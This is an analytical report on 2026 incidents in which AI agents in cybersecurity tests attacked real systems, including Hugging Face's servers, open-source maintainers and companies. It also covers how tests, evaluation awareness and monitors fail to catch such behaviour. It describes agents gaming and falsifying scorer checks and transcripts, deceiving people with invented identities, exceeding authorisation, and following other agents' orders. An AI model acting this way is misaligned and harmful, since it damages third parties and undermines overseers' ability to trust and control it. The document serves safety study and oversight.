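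Evaluators' expertise and the use of repeatable tests matter as well as access, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second group can repeat a test and get the same answer, readers don't have to rely as much on the first group's independence.

None of this answers Gyges's point about power. A company can withdraw METR's access whenever it wants, even if METR is honest, expert and well funded. Toner's examiners are regulators. Cotra also wants common rules, "enforced uniformly and fairly", partly because better security at one company won't stop the others from training agents inclined to cheat.

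Such judgments would matter even more if companies agreed to stop at set levels of capability until they had shown their safeguards were adequate. A company that judged its own safeguards would then also decide whether it could build something more capable.

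## Whether agents cause harm without being told to

Every attack rate in the calculations so far, such as one task in a hundred, has been hypothetical, because the researchers in the 2025 control experiments made the agents attack. Since then, agents have broken into other organisations' computers and tried to deceive strangers without being asked. The best-documented cases, which came to light in the summer of 2026, all happened in cybersecurity tests. The agents had orders to break into something, but nobody had told them to target the people and companies they chose.

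### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must use one particular weakness to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, the "flag", as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI ran these tasks with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the limit of its models' abilities. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

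Many of the tasks have no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness cannot be exploited in 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

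In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal service they used to install software. By July 4 they were using it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests on July 7 with tens of thousands of agents.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, the three outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

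Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have stopped there, because OpenAI's version of the automatic scorer gave full marks for the flag alone. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Nothing the agents did over the following days improved their scores.

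The agents spent those days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. The agent that had asked for help passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and this second agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap their target programs for easier ones. Others tried to falsify the records of their own work or tamper with the scoring. Agents that were running out of budget were recruited as volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, then reasoned that the sacrifice would help many others and apparently went ahead.

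Agents soon looked outside OpenAI for information about the scorer. On July 9, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The next day, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. On July 11, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

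In its technical account, OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also stored files in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Between then and July 19, when OpenAI noticed, agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

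### What the agents were after

The agents already had the answers to the test before the Hugging Face attack began. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reported this after the investigators published their findings, correcting early accounts that the agents were stealing the answers. In an interview with Axios, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

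The investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and used an AI model to classify their written reasons for joining. Agents could have more than one reason: 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the agents' messages are consistent with the labels, because most of their joint work in the days before the attack went into ways of fooling the scorer.

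Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their authorisation. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one of them reasoned. Another noted that the attack went beyond its task but carried on, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". Agents also vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to some data because they considered it manipulative, yet they continued to break into Hugging Face's servers. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did so.

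The attack rate in this incident depends on which agents are counted. Seven hundred attackers among tens of thousands of agents is between about 1% and 7%. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Multiplying the attack rate by the success rate treats each task as a separate event, which fails badly when one agent's request for help leads hundreds of others into an attack they might never have started alone.

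### Fake people and a real maintainer

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another incident later that month, in a test where agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

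In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

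Agents also sent people messages and files to get them to run malicious code. One left public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge. The institute found no resulting harm, but in several cases it thought that only someone's vigilance had prevented harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered the sequence its clearest example yet of an agent behaving in a sustained and possibly deceptive way toward a real person without being specifically told to.

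We can calculate a rate of bad runs for this test because we know the number of attempts, which we don't for the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only one of the ten bad runs, so Mythos 5 must have accounted for the other nine, or 21% of its runs.

Forty-three runs leave a lot of room for luck. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, which depends on the rate and the number of runs:

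√(0.21 × 0.79 / 43) ≈ 0.062, or about 6 percentage points

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval of 9% to 33%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 11% to 35%. A true rate of 11% would produce about five bad runs in 43 on average, and a rate of 35% about 15, so a result of nine would not be surprising in either case.

Both calculations assume that the runs were independent, but later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. If this dependence meant that the 43 runs contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 9% to 43%. The 21% rate may also be too high for an agent that starts without those accounts and files. If four of the nine bad runs would have been harmless without them, the rate would fall to 5 in 43, or 12%.

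The other models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, or 3%, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs between them. If those five models behave alike, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. But the models differ too much for the Mythos 5 figure to serve as a rate for agents in general.

The figure also isn't a rate for ordinary work. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The institute doesn't think this mistake explains all the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. It isn't yet sure when the agent understood that the people it was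 writing to were real.

### Claude on the real internet

That last uncertainty is at the centre of four incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An error in a test environment that an outside company had built left them connected to the real internet. Four models were involved, over seven runs:

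- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
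- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.

At least two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In its first account of three of the incidents, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, which would make the incidents closer to an accident. Anthropic later changed its mind, mainly because of experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Its researchers edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what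 it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs that the original had seen during the incident, one at a time. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about the possible damage.

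The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, and almost never questioned that assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The internal model that stopped may have done so by chance, because it kept attacking in most of the replays. Newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, but still often enough to worry Anthropic.

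Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the OpenAI agents. If an agent writes that it is attacking a company to learn about the scorer, and what it does next fits that reason, that still doesn't prove the reason caused the attack.

### Forty-four incidents and no rate

METR had been collecting cases before any of these came to light. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major AI developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results, and tried to hide what they had done. These incidents are good evidence that the problem extends beyond one company and one week in July.

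The count of incidents can't show how common the problem is, because nobody has published the number of tasks they came from. The rate would be one in a thousand if there were 44,000 tasks, but one in a million if there were 44 million. The count also depends on how hard people look, so a company that searches its records carefully will appear worse than one that never checks. It depends, too, on what people count as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face is a single incident with 700 attackers, while the UK test could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions.

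The rate of bad runs also depends on which transcripts are counted. The 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched contained seven bad runs, or one in 69 million. But in most of those transcripts, Claude had neither orders to attack anything nor a way to reach an outside system. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have got online. That search found six of the seven bad runs, or one in 23,500, which is nearly 3,000 times the rate for all the transcripts. To estimate its own risk, a company needs to divide the number of bad runs by the number of times its agents had a similar reason and opportunity to cause harm, which is much harder to count than transcripts.

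### Bad security or bad motives

The three sets of incidents differ in ways that matter for where to put the blame.

| | OpenAI | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents got online | They broke through the restrictions | The testers gave them access | A set-up error left access open |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified weakness | None on using the internet or manipulating people | None on which systems to attack |
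| Cooperation between agents | About 1,200 shared a message board | Some used what earlier agents had left | None |
| Concealment | Mostly aimed at the scorer | Aimed at the project's maintainer | None found |

Weak security contributed to all of these incidents. Anthropic believes its own wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. OpenAI's test lacked the protections its public products have. When the company later ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

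Someone who stresses security can add that these jobs were unusual. The testers had told the agents to break into things, removed the filters that normally stop them, and often given them a task with no legitimate solution. An agent updating a spreadsheet has much less reason to attack anybody.

Weak security made the harm possible in these cases, but it doesn't excuse the agents or explain why they went ahead. OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions about which weakness to use, and many of them acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company.

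OpenAI has found part of an explanation in its training. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that elaborate cheating became more frequent as the run went on. Agents searched for hidden files and scoring code, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased, which OpenAI attributes to training models to work in teams. These findings support the suspicion that reinforcement learning made the agents so interested in the scorer. But OpenAI claims only that the training may have contributed, and its agreement with the outside investigators prevented them from checking.

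Anthropic looked for a similar cause and didn't find one. Its researchers saw biased reasoning in some training runs, but it didn't become more common as training progressed.

Anthropic treats its own incidents as failures of both security and alignment, and that is the most convincing explanation for all three sets of incidents. The two explanations are compatible, because fixing either problem would probably have prevented the harm. Early statements emphasised security, perhaps because a set-up error is easier to find than a motive. Anthropic knew from the start how its models had got online, but a month after the first disclosure it was still analysing why they had behaved as they did (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

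### Cheating or sabotage

An agent can cause harm by cheating or by sabotage. An agent that cheats breaks the rules to finish its task or get a good score, and any harm is a side effect. One that commits sabotage means to damage the work of the people it serves, or to weaken their control over the agent. The difference is like that between a cashier who alters the records to get a short till through the evening count and one who robs the bank for the cash.

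In these incidents, agents cheated and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight. UK AISI thinks that the agent deceived people because doing so might help it solve the challenge. OpenAI's agents put enormous effort into fooling a scorer, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people. The clearest were the bland, misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. The agents also left 70,000 messages about their plans on OpenAI's own server, which deliberate saboteurs would be unlikely to do.

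Some of the behaviour does come close to causing harm. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts from the July incident, or about 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents meant to deceive only the scorer. But people and monitoring programs rely on the same transcripts to find out what an agent has done, and a transcript falsified to get a better score misleads them just as much as one falsified to hide sabotage.

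The agents also drifted away from their own tasks. Some stopped considering whether their work would help them score well and collected login details and access for the group. Others took orders from agents they knew nothing about. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems seemed wrong. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. None of the agents giving orders seems to have had a worse goal than a passing score, but agents this obedient might also have followed one with a more harmful goal.

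In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, and Platformer quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. This is one investigator's intuition, and it is hard to say what being halfway to a takeover would mean, but she has read more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

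The evidence against sabotage also has two weak points. The investigators relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it lied. Their investigation stopped at July 13, so it didn't cover the days when agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a rogue deployment there, though he doubted they had. OpenAI says it removed every foothold it knew of and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

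## Whether results from tests hold in real use

A company can't work out an attack rate for ordinary work from the incidents of 2026, so it has to rely mostly on tests to estimate its risk. Those tests can mislead it if they have too few trials, if they don't resemble the threat, or if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

Control experiments like Ctrl-Z largely avoid the last problem because the researchers make the agent attack. Whether the agent realises the situation is artificial hardly matters, unless it attacks badly on purpose. Tests of how often an agent would attack by itself can go wrong in all of these ways.

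### What a clean record proves

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether other models would do what Mythos 5 had done in UK AISI's July incident. They built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never did in three attempts at each exercise.

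A model with a small failure rate could also get through 300 runs by luck. If it fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

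p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean runs is 3/300, or 1%. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, but the record is compatible with any lower rate. The table shows what this bound could mean for a product that people use 100,000 times a day.

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
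|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The last column is a forecast only if real use resembles the trials, and most people don't use Opus 5.5 for hacking exercises with no easy solution. Still, a company that wants to rule out more than one failure a day needs far more than a few hundred trials.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. Claude Mythos 5.1 failed in one of its 300 runs. If Opus 5.5 had the same failure rate, it would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, so these results are no reason to think it is safer than Mythos 5.1.

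The 1% bound for Opus 5.5 is a little too low, because three attempts at the same exercise aren't independent. If a model always did the same thing in the same exercise, the repeats would add nothing and the bound would be 3%. Variety also matters because a test can miss rare situations. If a model fails only in one kind of situation, which accounts for 1% of what people ask it to do, a random selection of 100 exercises has a 37% chance of leaving it out, however many times each exercise is repeated.

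Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Before the summer of 2026, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

Records of real use could narrow this gap much faster than more tests. If a company checks 100,000 real uses and finds no failures, the bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in 100,000, provided the check would have caught every failure. If it would have caught only half, the bound is 6 in 100,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on testing before release and more on releasing models in stages and watching how they behave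 in use. Releasing in stages lets a company collect this evidence while fewer people are exposed to the model's mistakes, though some failures will still happen in real use.

### Tests that don't resemble the threat

Testing a monitor many times against the same weak attacker gives a precise measure only of how well it catches weak attackers. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found for UK AISI that a monitor can score far better in a standard test than against a better-prepared adversary.

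Whether the attacks in a test resemble real ones could easily matter more than sample size. If agents attack 10,000 times a year and the monitor misses 1% of attacks in a test, the company expects 100 successful attacks a year. If the monitor misses 10% of real attacks, there will be 1,000, and running more trials with the original attacks would not reveal the mistake. Griffin and colleagues therefore want a separate argument that the test attacks represent real ones before anyone treats the score as evidence about real use. They consider making that argument convincingly an open problem.

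Testers could at least report how the miss rate changes as they put more effort into the attacks. If it levelled off, they would have some reason to think they were near the worst case, but if it was still rising when they stopped, it would only be a lower bound on the worst case. They can also run monitors on transcripts of real misbehaviour, as Anthropic did after its incidents, though a handful of cases is too few to estimate a miss rate and a future adversary may be subtler.

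Tests of an agent's motives have the same weakness, and two attempts to recreate the summer's incidents show how much the results depend on the test's design. Anthropic counted runs in which a model did anything severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. UK AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code, which a model usually made only after several earlier steps.

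| Model | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was far ahead in both tests, but for Mythos 5.1 the two rates differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the difference must come from what the testers counted. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs in the UK test, so counting fake identities alone would have more than tripled its rate. The scenarios also differed, and Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks this made its rates higher than a fixed set-up would have.

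A company couldn't use either column as the attack rate in the multiplication. It would also have to know how often its agents meet impossible tasks or unclear permissions in real use, which Anthropic says it doesn't know. If such situations came up once in a thousand uses and Opus 5 misbehaved in 31% of them, 100,000 uses would produce 31 harmful runs. If they came up once in a hundred uses, there would be 310. Counting these situations in records of real use would narrow the gap more than another simulated exercise.

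The reasons models gave for stopping also matter. GPT-5.5 didn't try to deliver malicious code in any of its 500 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its rate of attempts, lower than the bound for Opus 5.5. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had met or expected a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models stopped by obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier.

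A model's answers about whether an action is right don't reliably predict what it will do. The UK researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's progress from just before it submitted the malicious code in the July incident, and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task in a simulation, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with 16 additions. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people, though for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers worded the question differently.

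### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The problem had been growing for at least a year. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was so much better than earlier models at spotting tests that researchers struggled to tell whether it was well aligned or only behaving well because it was being tested. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and did so most in scenarios about dangers such as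 resisting shutdown. A false pass would be most serious in those scenarios. The 29% and the 96% come from different tests, so they can't show how fast awareness is rising.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. If it suspected a test just as often during real work, it couldn't use that suspicion to tell the two apart. The danger comes from a model that suspects a test much more often when it is in one. To measure this, developers would have to publish how often the same model suspects a test in real use and in tests. OpenAI has published only the rate in real use, reporting that a model used internally reasoned that it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time.

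The 2026 Singapore Consensus concludes that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, "erodes trust in the validity of some assessments". Singapore AISI's list of research priorities includes tests that still work on such models, because a model that recognises a test might hide unwanted aims or understate what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

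Models may suspect they are being tested more often than researchers detect, because researchers usually look for this awareness in what a model writes as it reasons. In the UK exercises, Mythos 5 wrote about a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, but a model could also suspect a test without writing that down.

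A model that suspects its situation is not real may behave better or worse than it would in real use. It has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, but if it thinks only that its surroundings are fake, and not that anyone is judging its conduct, it may decide that its actions can't hurt anyone. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attacked in 32%. It might or might not be more careful on the real internet. The researchers left it out of their main study of the incident because its awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

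### Better training or better guessing

On October 23, 2026, UK AISI published its investigation and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both found that newer Claude models behaved far better than Mythos 5, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

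Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment it published in September. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks meant to teach limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded only accepting failure. It then tested this version in 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and scored how far the model twisted evidence to justify going ahead, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after training with the additional tasks, and 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released.

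Both versions started from the same point, so comparing them is much better than comparing an old model with a new one. The comparison shows that training can change the score. But the extra tasks may have taught the model either to respect limits or that an impossible task is probably a test in which stopping earns a reward. Either lesson would improve its score in simulated scenarios.

UK AISI's evidence is that the newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Simple arithmetic shows why it hesitates to credit the training. Take a model that attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it becomes suspicious in 98% of runs, its attack rate in the test is

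2% × 60% = 1.2%

Now take a model that suspects a test in only 2% of runs and has much better motives, so that it attacks in 1.2% of the others:

98% × 1.2% ≈ 1.2%

The two models get the same score, but in a similar real situation that neither mistakes for a test, the first would attack 60% of the time and the second 1.2%.

Counting only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested may leave very few. If a model had no failures in 300 runs but suspected a test in 96% of them, only 12 runs would remain. Twelve runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Those 12 might also be unusual in other ways, or include some in which the model suspected a test but didn't say so.

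Both explanations may be true. Training that makes a model more careful could also make it think harder about where it is and who might be affected, which would make it both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to attack. The correlation that worries UK AISI would then appear even if the better behaviour carried over to real use. On the published evidence, Anthropic has shown that training probably helped, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement would carry over.

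Researchers could learn more by varying only how much the model suspects it is being tested. They could run one scenario in several versions, with more or fewer signs that it is artificial, and see whether the attack rate rises as suspicion falls. They could also give Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 ordinary supervised work and compare how they behave. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, to make its tests more realistic. Realism will probably get harder to achieve as models get better at noticing small flaws.

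### Why a failed test still counts

Testing is still useful because failures are much more informative than passes. For example, a company might think there is a 5% chance that its model is only pretending to be well behaved, and run a set of tests that a pretender fails half the time and an honest model fails by accident 1% of the time. A pass would lower the chance that the model is pretending to about 2.6%, while a failure would raise it to about 72%. A pass is weaker evidence the better a pretender is at recognising tests, but a failure remains strong evidence as long as honest models rarely fail.

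UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research by any model in one set of tests, but warned that models' growing awareness of being evaluated made such results less certain. It also placed models partway through sabotage that had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview will therefore sometimes continue sabotage, but the absence of unprompted sabotage in tests doesn't establish what it would do unobserved.

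The usual objection is that a model may fail a test only because it knows the situation is fake. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, every model that did something severely harmful had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. UK AISI recommends treating such failures as important evidence anyway, because in the summer's incidents Claude models also said that real people and real companies were fake. A model that attacks whenever it thinks it is in an exercise is dangerous if it often mistakes real situations for exercises.

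A failed test is better evidence that a behaviour exists than of how common it will be, but a company still has to act on it. Anthropic trained two complete versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of the tasks that teach limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

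## Whether overseers can notice harm in time

A company that can't predict from tests how its agents will behave can at least monitor them as they work. Monitoring prevents harm only if the monitor flags the harmful session, a person takes the flag seriously, and somebody stops the agent in time. One of OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff who looked into it let the tests continue.

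### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained in 2000 why alarms about rare events are so often wrong. His subject was software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, but he began with the example of a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, the test finds 99 of the 100 people who are ill but also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

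The base rate is the share of people who have the disease to begin with, and the fallacy is to ignore it. With AI agents, it is the share of sessions that are harmful. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, 10 of them are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those. It flags nine harmful sessions and misses one. If it also flags 1% of the harmless sessions, it adds about 10,000 false alarms:

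999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000

People then have 10,009 flags to review. At five minutes each, that takes 834 hours, so the company would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers to find nine harmful sessions a day. The table shows what happens if the monitor raises fewer false alarms and still catches nine.

| Harmless sessions flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
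| 1% | 10,009 | 1 in 1,112 | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 1 in 112 | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 109 | 1 in 12 | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 19 | about half | 1.6 hours |

Catching more of the harmful sessions would hardly help the reviewers. A monitor that caught all 10 but still flagged 1% of harmless sessions would give them 10,010 flags, with one in 1,001 real. Axelsson concluded for the same reason that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system. He imagined a small office network with two break-ins a day among about 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught both break-ins would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he expected that by then everyone would ignore them.

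He based that expectation on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had done the experiment with computer security staff. The studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If so, even the last row of the table might not be good enough. Although this evidence comes from other jobs, it fits the result of Anthropic's experiment, in which testers grew less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they answered more requests. Axelsson also cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

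A session that the monitor doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless, but mostly because harmful sessions are rare. In the example, about 99.9999% of unflagged sessions are harmless, compared with 99.999% of all sessions if there were no monitor. A company that advertises the percentage of unflagged sessions that are harmless therefore tells its customers almost nothing about how well its monitoring works.

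Companies can reduce the workload by having a second monitor check the flags before people see them. If it keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, the 10,009 flags become about 108, which people can review in nine hours. But it also discards some real flags, so the two monitors together catch only 81% of harmful sessions. If both monitors flag the same harmless sessions, most of the false alarms will still reach the reviewers.

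As a model becomes better aligned, a smaller share of the monitor's flags is real. If training cut harmful sessions from ten a day to one, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless sessions would still raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only one flag in 112 would be real, compared with one in 12 before. The company would be much safer, but its reviewers would have more reason to stop paying attention.

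### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic started looking for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about three months. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally only run automatic reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

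That search missed the fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant runs overlooked a whole set of them. Staff found the January incident seven months later, in August. A better monitor would not have helped, because nobody had given the monitor the transcripts of those runs.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents working for other agents. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

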